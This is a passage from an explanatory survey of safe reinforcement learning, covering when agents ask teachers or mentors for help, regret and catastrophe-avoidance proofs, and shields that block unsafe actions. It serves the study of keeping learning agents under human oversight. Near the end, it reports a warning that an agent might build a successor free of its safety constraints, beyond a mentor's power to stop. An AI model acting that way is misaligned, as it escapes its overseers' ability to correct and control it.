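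In PI-SRL, the agent flies from the beginning using the cases in its memory, and the program adds a new case only where the teacher had to act. When the researchers instead recorded 100 simulated helicopter flights by the teacher, they got 600,000 cases, and a policy that copied them kept crashing. Later in PI-SRL, when the agent tries to improve on the teacher, the program adds cases from a flight only if the flight's total reward was close to the best so far.

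The method assumes that nearby states need similar actions and that no disaster lies inside the known area. These assumptions are reasonable for a hovering helicopter but not for the lava world. Squares 33 and 43 are neighbours, so with any threshold above one square, an agent that remembers 33 would treat 43, which contains lava, as part of the known area.

García and Fernández, who also designed PI-SRL, acknowledge another weakness. By the time the agent crosses the threshold, it may be too late for the teacher to help. Their successor algorithm, PR-SRL, replaces the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, which gives the probability of following the teacher. One such curve is

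$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.6)}}$$

With this curve, the drone follows the teacher 27 percent of the time at a distance of 0.5 and 98 percent of the time at a distance of 1.0. The teacher therefore starts to help before the drone leaves known territory. But at a distance of 1.0, the drone still ignores the teacher in one of every 50 steps, whereas with PI-SRL it would always follow the teacher.

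An agent can also become familiar with a situation without learning to handle it. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) considers a teacher who is absent early in training. The agent settles on a mediocre policy, its surroundings stop being new and its uncertainty falls, so it rarely asks for advice when the teacher arrives.

Ilhan and colleagues measure novelty with two small networks. One is random and never changes, and the other learns to predict its output. The prediction error is large for states the second network hasn't trained on. They train the second network only on states where the agent received advice, so a state stays new until the teacher has helped with it, however often the agent has been there. In a gridworld and simplified Atari games, this method performed about as well as the best existing ones, and it had a clear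 advantage where those methods tend to fail. The aim was to help the agent learn faster with a limited amount of advice, so the experiments do not show whether the method prevents accidents.

### When the teacher takes over

In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) gave a human teacher a simple interface to a learning agent. The teacher watched the agent and supplied an action whenever one seemed necessary. Otherwise, the agent followed its own policy. García and Fernández describe Vidal and colleagues' robot, whose teacher holds a wireless joystick. Pressing a button punishes the robot and gives the teacher control. The teacher can then move the robot to a better position and press a second button to let it continue.

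In these systems the agent doesn't need to recognise when it is in trouble. García and Fernández object that there is no rule for the best moment to intervene, and that constant monitoring may be too demanding.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of control to a car. It builds on DAgger, a method for training a program to imitate an expert. In DAgger, the learner does part of the driving and the expert provides the correct action for every situation that comes up, so the learner gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. At each step, a weighted coin toss decides whether the car follows the expert or the learner. This is unpleasant for a human expert because the car responds to the steering wheel only some of the time. People may then overcorrect, which is unsafe and also spoils the examples.

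In HG-DAgger, the person takes control by turning the wheel, drives for as long as they want, and returns control by pressing a button. The program learns only from the person's actions during these takeovers and from an initial set of demonstrations. It imitates the person and receives no reward, so HG-DAgger is not reinforcement learning, and neither are SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, the two gates in the next part. The question of when to switch control is the same in both kinds of learning.

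The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions, then trained for five more rounds with about 2,000 actions per round. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. Plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times, while DAgger had one collision and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little data from the real car to draw firm conclusions.

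The takeovers also provided a way to measure danger. The learner consisted of several networks, and each time the person took over, the program recorded how much the networks' outputs differed, which the paper calls doubt. It averaged the last quarter of these records to set a threshold, because the learner was closer to its final form by then. In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times fewer collisions per metre when it started in situations with doubt below the threshold than in similar situations with doubt above it. This suggests that a person's takeovers can be used to determine when a program should call for help, although Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to evaluate the finished policy.

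HG-DAgger relies on the person for safety during training. Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

### Gates that predict trouble

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, automated the decision about when the teacher steps in. In their method, SafeDAgger, a driving network receives only camera images from a racing simulator, while the teacher has the exact positions of all the cars. A second network, the safety policy, predicts without querying the teacher whether the driving network's steering would differ from the teacher's by more than a set amount. If it predicts a larger difference, the teacher drives.

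The threshold for the squared difference was 0.0025, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, or 2.5 percent of the full range. About a fifth of the initial training examples exceeded it. After ordinary imitation training, the driving network could not reliably complete the test tracks on its own. With the safety policy, it drove perfectly, and the teacher was in control 7 percent of the time without traffic and 11 percent with traffic. The teacher's share fell as training continued.

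The safety policy's task is easier than the driving network's. It might only need to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one, while the driving network has to find the right steering angle. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicts disagreement one second ahead, with similar results. But their teacher was a program that could take over instantly. A person who has been looking elsewhere may need more than one second to take over, and a car at 50 miles per hour travels about 22 metres each second.

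Disagreement is also a poor measure of danger. In an example from *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a large difference from the teacher's action may be harmless while a robot gripper moves through empty space, but a small difference can ruin the attempt when the gripper is about to grasp an object. A trigger could instead compare how much reward the two actions are likely to bring. Novelty alone isn't a sufficient trigger either, because a robot can fail repeatedly at a difficult step it has seen many times.

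ThriftyDAgger therefore combines two measures. Novelty is how much the actions proposed by several copies of the policy vary, after each copy has trained on a different sample of the data. Risk is

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}_G(s,a)$$

where Q̂_G is the estimated probability that the robot will reach its goal, discounted by the time this takes. If either measure exceeds its threshold, the robot calls the person. The program returns control to the robot once the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. This gap between the thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth.

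Because of the discount, risk partly depends on how far away the goal is. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps still has a risk of 0.39.

The person chooses a budget, such as 1 percent of steps, and the program sets both thresholds so that 1 percent of the states visited so far would exceed each one. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15 percent of steps and risk on 0.79 percent, each close to the budget but together almost twice as much. This kind of budget also makes the robot ask for help when it is doing badly compared with its own usual performance, so a clumsy robot gets too little help and a skilled one asks for help in situations it could handle.

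Hoque and colleagues tested the gates on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. They included LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers. The first two columns of numbers are averages for successful training attempts.

| Method | Interventions per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 |
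|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 | 20 |

ThriftyDAgger called the person least often but kept them in control longest. The person carried out about 42 percent of the actions in these attempts, compared with 17 percent under HG-DAgger, so some of the improvement may come from learning from more human examples. That can't explain all of it, because a version without the novelty measure used 35.1 human actions per attempt and succeeded only 49 times.

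Whether this saves effort depends on how disruptive each interruption is. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

$$B = C \times (L + I)$$

where C is the number of interventions, I is the number of actions in each one, and L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in steps. With the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less work than SafeDAgger only if L is more than about 8 steps. For someone who is already watching the robot, SafeDAgger might be less work. For someone who has to stop doing something else, ThriftyDAgger probably is.

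A study tested the second situation with 10 people, who each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, the person played a memory card game and turned to a robot only when it requested help. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, and the person found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, they completed 5.1 tasks and the person found 21 pairs. With HG-DAgger, the person had no card game and watched all three robots, but the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks. Letting a person decide when to step in evidently works less well when the person has several robots to watch.

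### Calling for help after the mistake

A robot arm that knocks a mug off the table can't continue until someone picks the mug up. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call this an irreversible state, one the agent can't recover from by itself. In ordinary training, someone has to watch for such states. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate whether the current state is reversible, and the agent asks for a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5.

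The request therefore comes after the mug has fallen. This saves a person from watching a stuck robot but doesn't prevent the fall. After entering some such states, the agent also learns to avoid them, because the program gives any action that leads to one a lower value than every reversible alternative. Agents that ask before acting need a different design, and some have been proven to avoid irreversible mistakes under certain assumptions.

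When the person comes to reset the robot, they also label some of its recent states for the classifier. Once the mug falls to the floor, it stays out of reach until the reset, so the program can find the moment of the fall by having the person label the middle state, then repeating this on whichever half contains the fall. This takes about 15 labels for a stretch of 25,000 steps.

In a simulated task with a mug, the agent needed 80 resets and 1,021 labels. In a task where it inserted a peg into a hole, it needed 124 resets and 2,083 labels. In both tasks, that was about one reset every 25,000 steps, and the requests became rarer as training went on. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets and 8,748 labels, while a similar method that labels every step used 3 million labels.

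Xie and colleagues prove that the agent's policy approaches the best possible one as the classifier becomes more accurate. If the classifier's error is at most δ in every state, the loss in value is at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min} + \epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards and ε is how far the penalty lies below the lowest reward. This is a weak guarantee for long tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent can never collect more than 100 in total, but an error of 1 percent already allows a loss of more than 200.

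The classifier can also misjudge dangers that first appear late in training. It may rate a new kind of irreversible state as reversible, so the agent carries on without asking for help. Saunders and colleagues had the same difficulty, but here the mistake mainly wastes training time.

### What the person is free to do

The triggers make different demands on the teacher and fail in different ways.

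| Trigger | Who must stay attentive | Likely misses | Likely needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar Q-values (Clouse) | Teacher, on call | Dangers the agent has never tried | States where any action will do |
| Distance from memory (PI-SRL) | Automatic teacher, on call | Dangers close to familiar states | New but harmless states |
| Person's judgement (HG-DAgger) | Person, at all times | Dangers too fast or subtle for a person | Takeovers the agent didn't need |
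| Predicted disagreement (SafeDAgger) | Teacher, ready to act at once | Moments when small errors matter | Harmless differences in style |
| Novelty and risk (ThriftyDAgger) | Person, on call | States that all copies of the policy misjudge in the same way | The worst moments of a skilled robot |
| Irreversibility (PAINT) | Person, on call without urgency | The mistake itself | States wrongly rated as irreversible |

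A person on call can look away only if the machine can safely wait for help. In the study with the card game, robots stood idle until the person reached them, for about 26 steps on average with ThriftyDAgger. A robot arm can usually wait safely, but a car on a motorway can't, so it needs either a driver who is already watching or an automatic controller that can take over immediately. Gates save the most human time on tasks where a pause is harmless, which excludes many of the most dangerous tasks.

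### Thresholds that change with the situation

A fixed threshold treats the same predicted risk alike on a familiar road and a strange one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use a threshold that falls when the car meets something unexpected. Their method, SAGE, has a learned model of the environment that predicts the next state and the probability ĉ of a safety violation, such as a collision. It combines this probability with the model's uncertainty σ̂ into a danger score, which the paper calls fear:

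$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

An expert takes over when F exceeds the threshold

$$\tau = \tau_{\max} - \rho\,(\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})$$

where ρ measures how wrong the model's recent predictions have been. Suppose β is 0.5, ĉ is 0.3 and σ̂ is 0.5, so that F is 0.4. Let the threshold range from 0.2 to 0.6. On a familiar road with ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.56 and the agent keeps driving. On a strange road with ρ = 0.9, it is 0.24 and the expert takes over, although the predicted danger is the same.

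The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The agent later learns from the expert's takeovers. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving, in scenarios from recorded traffic and in tests with a real mobile robot. They also report that the agent did its tasks about as well as strong existing policies.

SAGE may not always call the expert in time, for two reasons. First, it can measure surprise only after something unexpected has happened, so the threshold falls one step late. The danger score can look several steps ahead, but this helps only if the model can predict the danger. Second, the uncertainty σ̂ averages how unsure each of several models is about its own prediction. If the models make confident predictions that contradict one another, σ̂ stays low, even though their disagreement is a good reason to call the expert.

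Thresholds can also change over time. Some systems intervene less as the agent improves, and Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget at night, when fewer operators are available. However, the robots would still need at least as much help at night.

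## Can an agent that asks for help avoid irreversible mistakes?

Experiments can show that an agent usually asks for help in time, but irreversible mistakes call for stronger assurance. Several researchers have proved that an agent can learn with very few such mistakes if it has a mentor, a teacher who shows it what to do whenever it asks. The mentor must be safe, and the most practical version of this result also requires that the agent can measure how similar a new situation is to earlier ones. The agent eventually does about as well as the mentor and hardly ever asks for help, but reaching that point can take a very long time.

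### Regret

Theorists judge a learning agent by its regret, which is a reference policy's total reward over T steps minus the agent's. Every learner loses some reward at first, so the usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than T, which makes the average loss per step shrink toward zero. If regret equals √T, for example, the agent loses an average of 0.01 per step over 10,000 steps (100 in total) and 0.001 per step over a million steps (1,000 in total).

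Reinforcement learning algorithms that learn to act well essentially try everything and keep what works. Most proofs that they succeed therefore assume that no mistake is permanent, for example because someone regularly resets the agent.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2026) shows what can go wrong when an agent can't ask for help, using an example called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other to a state that gives 0, and the agent can never leave either state. It has no way to know in advance which action is which. If it picks the wrong one, it finds out only after it can no longer switch, and its regret over 1,000 steps is 999. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of about 500, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower expected regret.

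Some definitions of regret don't capture this problem because they compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent in Hell has no further regret under these definitions, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Cohen and colleagues point out that the usual definition of eventually optimal behaviour has the same flaw. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If the mentor went to Heaven, the regret of an agent in Hell grows by 1 per step.

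### What the agent has to work with

The agent in their paper gets a single attempt, with no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment. There can be infinitely many states, so it may never see the same one twice. It doesn't observe its reward, and its only source of information is the mentor, who shows the action they would take in the current state. Regret is measured against the mentor's policy, which need not be the best possible.

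An agent that asked at every step would be as safe as the mentor but would save no work. To ask less, it has to reuse old advice in new states, which is only safe if similar states call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization:

$$|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

Here μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and π^m(s) is the mentor's action there. The left side is the change in risk from using advice meant for s′ in state s. If L is 0.5 and the two states are 0.02 apart, using that advice adds at most one percentage point of risk. The results about reward need the same kind of assumption about the probabilities of the next state.

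### The algorithm

With two possible actions, the agent works like this:

1. Before it starts, it draws up a finite list of policies that approximates every policy the mentor might have, and gives each the same weight.
2. In each state, the policies vote. If policies with 70 percent of the weight favour an action, the agent proposes that action with probability 0.7.
3. The agent searches its memory for the nearest state in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores it with the current state.
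4. Otherwise, the agent carries out its own proposal.
5. At random steps, with a fixed probability, it also asks the mentor in order to improve its voting. It cuts the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer to about 37 percent of its old value, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose the state is a single number from 0 to 1, the slipperiness of a road, and the actions are to drive on or stop. The mentor has driven on at 0.30 and stopped at 0.70, and ε is 0.1. At 0.35, the agent can drive on without asking, because 0.30 is within ε. If it proposes to stop at 0.35, it has to ask, because the mentor's nearest stop, at 0.70, is more than ε away. At 0.50, it has to ask before taking either action.

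The distance ε shrinks as the planned run gets longer. For a run of T steps and a state made up of n numbers, the paper sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). On the slippery road, a run of a million steps gives an ε of 0.001. In the lava world, where neighbouring squares are one unit apart, ε would be below 1 in any run longer than one step. The agent would therefore ask on its first visit to every square and would not mistake square 43 for its safe neighbour, the way PI-SRL could.

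### How often it asks and how much it loses

Plaut and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the expected regret and number of requests are at most

$$\text{regret:}\quad L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right) \qquad \text{requests:}\quad T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)$$

D is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the mentor's policy might be. It is the largest number of states for which the possible policies can produce every combination of the two actions. If the mentor always stops above some level of slipperiness, d is 1, because no such rule stops on the less slippery of two roads and continues on the other. The number σ, between 0 and 1, is small if the environment can concentrate on a few awkward states. If the environment can choose each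 state exactly, the proof needs a stricter measure of flexibility, and even the slipperiness rule is too flexible by that measure.

Both exponents are below 1, so regret per step and requests per step go to zero, though slowly if the state has many dimensions. The table omits all factors except the power of T.

| Numbers describing the state (n) | Requests in a million steps | Length of run before requests fall to 1 percent of steps |
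|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ steps |

The cause is the number of unfamiliar states. If ε is 0.1, about 10 points spaced at least ε apart fit on a line of length 1, but at least 10 billion fit in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good summary of it might have far fewer.

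### Why the proof works

In the slippery road example, over a million steps, if the agent saw the mentor's answer at every step, its vote would be wrong on the order of d log T + 1/σ times in total. Instead, it learns from about 32,000 random requests, or one in every 32 steps, so it makes about 32 times as many mistakes.

These mistakes only matter in familiar states, because the mentor acts in the unfamiliar ones. Each mistake therefore adds at most Lε, or 0.001L, to the risk of catastrophe. Multiplying this by the number of mistakes bounds the total extra risk for the whole run at about 0.032 × L(d log T + 1/σ). The total matters because even a risk of 0.1 percent per step leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The bound on the total gets smaller in longer runs, because an agent that plans for a longer run uses a smaller ε.

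The last part of the proof turns this result about risk into one about reward. The agent can lose reward by taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same state, or by ending up in worse states. The first loss is at most 1 per mistake. To bound the second, the proof relies on the agent never needing to know which outcomes are catastrophic, so the risk bound holds for any choice of them. This limits how much the agent's chances of being in any group of states can differ from the mentor's. If the total extra risk is R, this difference reduces reward by at most R per step, or TR over the run. Ignoring the logarithm, R shrinks like T^(−1/4) for the slippery road, so TR grows like T^(3/4), the exponent in the regret bound.

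### What fails without the assumptions

Without a mentor, the agent faces the Heaven or Hell problem again. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had already proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a mentor alone is not enough either. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

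The construction divides the states between 0 and 1 into many small sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the next. With 10,000 sections, L = 1 and a million steps, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per step. But an agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Its chance of surviving the run is roughly 1 in 77,000. Local generalization holds throughout, so the agent fails because the mentor's policy has no pattern to learn.

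Local generalization is just as necessary. Without it, one departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that an agent can't achieve this if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks toward zero, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

The 2024 paper also contained an algorithm that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, but that was its only goal, and a car could do well at it by never leaving the garage. The paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects, and the 2026 paper proves that it can. The newer method also works with any suitable prediction algorithm, and its agent asks for help less often. For the slippery road and a million steps, requests fall from the order of 100,000 to 32,000, while the bound on total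 extra risk rises from about 0.01 to 0.03, again ignoring other factors.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had earlier proved a regret bound for an agent that asks for help, but only for finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. Given enough time, such an agent can ask about every state, so it does not need to measure how similar states are.

### An agent that assumes the worst

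*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not use a measure of similarity. The agent keeps a large set of world models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

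Suppose the agent is on square 33. In its most probable model, at 60 percent, moving right is a shortcut worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0.7. In the next model, at 30 percent, moving right ends all reward and moving up is worth 0.6. With β = 0.5, the agent consults only the first model and moves right, into the lava. With β = 0.8, it consults both models and moves up, because the worst-case value of moving up is 0.6 and that of moving right is 0.

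Such an agent would rarely explore, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. At each step, it randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero, meaning that every option might end in disaster.

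Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the agent's first fall into lava. The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where w_E is the initial probability of a particular false model. In this model, the world is exactly like the real one until E happens, and then all rewards are zero forever. Since the two worlds are identical until E, no observation can count against the false model more than against the true one. If β is high enough, the false model stays among those the agent consults, and any plan that causes E looks worthless. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, although a program with limited computing time must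 be able to recognise it.

This property requires extreme pessimism. If w_E is one in a million, a pessimism level of β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, and 99 percent safety needs β = 0.99999999. The agent also can't distinguish a new disaster from a new success.

The computation is a far bigger problem, because in the general case the agent has to weigh infinitely many models and plan by going through every possible future. With 4 actions, 10 observations and 2 rewards, each step has 80 possible combinations. The version of the algorithm that approximates the best value to within 0.01, with γ = 0.9, looks 44 steps ahead and so considers more than 10⁸³ futures. The theorems also don't specify how long "eventually" is.

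### A simpler pessimist

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply and prove how fast their agent learns. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L. Long experience makes such a loss seem improbable in familiar situations, but it becomes plausible again in a new kind of situation. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over.

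The agent matches or beats its best mentor at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, whatever the dimension of the state. It also never causes an event before a mentor does, provided L is large enough. But the required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be on the order of 10³⁰. The paper's limit on how often the agent calls a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L, so at that setting the agent could call one at every step of any realistic run without exceeding the limit.

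The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn, and the "vanishing frequency" of these handovers, too, takes many steps to become small. With the theorem's schedule and γ = 0.99, a mentor would still be in control about 70 percent of the time after a million steps, and about 4 percent after a trillion.

Both pessimistic agents have performance guarantees that compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position. This standard is lenient because an agent already in Hell is compared only with a mentor who starts there too. Only the safety theorems offer assurance against traps, and they don't cover a disaster that the agent sets up and the mentor completes, such as when a mentor takes over a car that is already skidding. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how well mentors can avoid bad events when they take over situations that other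 policies created. They also warn that an agent might build a successor without its safety constraints, and that a mentor might be powerless to stop this.

### Obstacles in practice

The experimental evidence is limited. Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee, an agent that is more likely to let its mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing agents designed to become optimal. This result is encouraging but doesn't show that the method scales. Ebtekar and Cohen say their own agent still needs experimental validation, and Plaut and colleagues say theirs is not ready for practical use.

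All these agents depend on a safe mentor. The mentor has an easier job than the overseers in the Atari experiments, who had to recognise every catastrophic action. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves. But the guarantees are only relative to the mentor's performance, so if the mentor crashes in one run out of 100, an agent that matches the mentor crashes about as often. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

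The mentor must also be available immediately. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of 0. When it doesn't abstain, it follows an existing policy that works in familiar situations but can do unlimited harm in unfamiliar ones. The paper's algorithm acts only where it can limit the possible damage, and its average regret goes to zero if the situations come independently from a fixed distribution. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would help. Abstaining also has to be harmless, as it is for a program that reads X-rays and can leave a case to a doctor.

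Measuring similarity may be the hardest requirement. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a program that compared spots by size alone would treat two very different cases as similar. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant state, not a full description of what makes states similar, but the proof assumes that it gets this distance exactly right. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which doesn't exist. An error is dangerous because the agent would confidently use the wrong advice without asking for help.

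The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. For a million steps and d = 3, the proof allows the list of voting policies to contain up to 7 × 10²² entries, though related methods avoid writing out such a list. The agent may need fewer requests in practice than the bounds allow, because the bounds cover the worst case, in which it has to explore the whole space of states. A real car spends most of its time in a small part of that space. Plaut and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

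## How does a program check an action and correct it?

The agents that ask a mentor for help start without a model of their environment. If engineers have a reliable model, a program can use it to calculate where an action would lead and block the action if the outcome is dangerous. Unlike the Atari blockers, the program doesn't need examples of catastrophes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that guarantee safety in this way from the first step of training, as long as the model is right.

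Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s toward a wall 14 m away. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and makes a new decision every half second. The agent proposes to hold its speed, which would leave the car 9 m from the wall at the next decision. With these brakes, a car at speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 m at this speed. Even with full braking from then on, the car would hit the wall at about 3.2 m/s. The program therefore has to reject the proposal almost two seconds before the crash would happen.

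### What counts as a safe action

Krasowski and colleagues define a safety function φ, which takes a state s and an action a:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the program has verified that } a \text{ is safe in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The provably safe actions in a state are those for which φ is 1. The program may reject a safe action because it can't prove that the action is safe, but it must never approve an unsafe one.

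The program approves an action only if every state that might follow satisfies the safety rules and has at least one approved action of its own. Holding speed fails the second condition because it can leave the car 9 m from the wall, where it hasn't yet collided but no action can prevent a collision.

The guarantee follows by induction. The agent starts in a state that has an approved action, and it takes one. By definition, the next state obeys the rules and also has an approved action. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never runs out of safe actions. If the task has a fixed end, the last state only has to obey the rules. The guarantee holds however the agent chooses among approved actions, even if it is untrained and acts at random.

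The definition looks circular, because approval now depends on approval later. Engineers avoid this problem by finding a control invariant set, which is a set of states from which they know a way to stay safe forever. For the car, it contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/10. Full braking keeps the car in this set, because each metre it travels towards the wall also shortens its stopping distance by a metre. The program then only has to check that the car will still be in the set half a second later.

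If the car brakes at b m/s² for half a second, its speed falls to 10 − 0.5b and it ends up 9 + 0.125b metres from the wall. The action passes if

$$\frac{(10 - 0.5b)^2}{10} \le 9 + 0.125b$$

which is true when b is at least about 0.91. The provably safe actions are therefore to brake at anything from 0.91 to 5 m/s².

### Shields from written rules

For the car, a short formula describes the whole safe set. Other rules depend on the order of events. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. They write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". If each step lasts one second, the valve rule could be

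$$G\,(\text{opens} \rightarrow \text{open} \wedge X\,\text{open} \wedge XX\,\text{open})$$

A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks what matters for the rule. Here it would record whether the valve is closed or has been open for one, two, or at least three seconds. Closing the valve too early puts the automaton into a forbidden state.

The program then combines the automaton with a simplified model of the environment and treats the result as a game between the agent and the environment. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to solve it:

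1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as dangerous.
2. Also mark every state in which the environment can force the agent into a dangerous state, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new states.
4. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that cannot lead to a dangerous state.

In one example, a drone delivers packages among buildings in windy conditions. In one empty cell of the map, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind can blow it into a building either way. The first round of the search marks this cell as dangerous. Later rounds mark cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

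The resulting table of permitted actions is the shield. It blocks only actions that could endanger the agent, and otherwise leaves the agent free to pursue its reward. Its guarantee holds only if the model is conservative, meaning that the model includes everything the real environment can do. If the wind can blow the drone two cells sideways and the model allows only one, the guarantee doesn't apply.

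The search takes time proportional to the size of the game, which grows quickly as variables are added. With ten variables that can each take ten values, there are ten billion states. Koenighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more. Krasowski and colleagues add that the computation required also grows exponentially with the length of the rule. Engineers can leave out variables that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. Removing one of the ten variables in the example above would make the game ten times smaller.

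Sometimes no action is completely safe, for example because a sensor might fail at any moment. A probabilistic shield then approves an action if the agent could still keep the chance of disaster within the next h steps below a limit ε. The agent's total risk can still exceed that limit over repeated actions. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, a shortcut carries a 6 percent risk each time, and a slower route carries none. The shield permits the shortcut at every step, because the agent could always take the slower route afterwards. An agent that takes the shortcut four times runs a total risk of 22 percent. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but prefer it to a shield that tracks past risks, which would be harder to compute and would restrict an agent for risks it had already taken without harm.

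### Checks for moving machines

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a program can't list every state of a car or drone. Instead, it can calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the machine might be in after an action. For example, a slope or a gust of wind could change the car's acceleration by up to 0.4 m/s² either way. If the car tried to hold its speed for half a second, it would then end up 8.95 to 9.05 m from the wall, moving at 9.8 to 10.2 m/s. The program approves an action only if every state in the set is safe.

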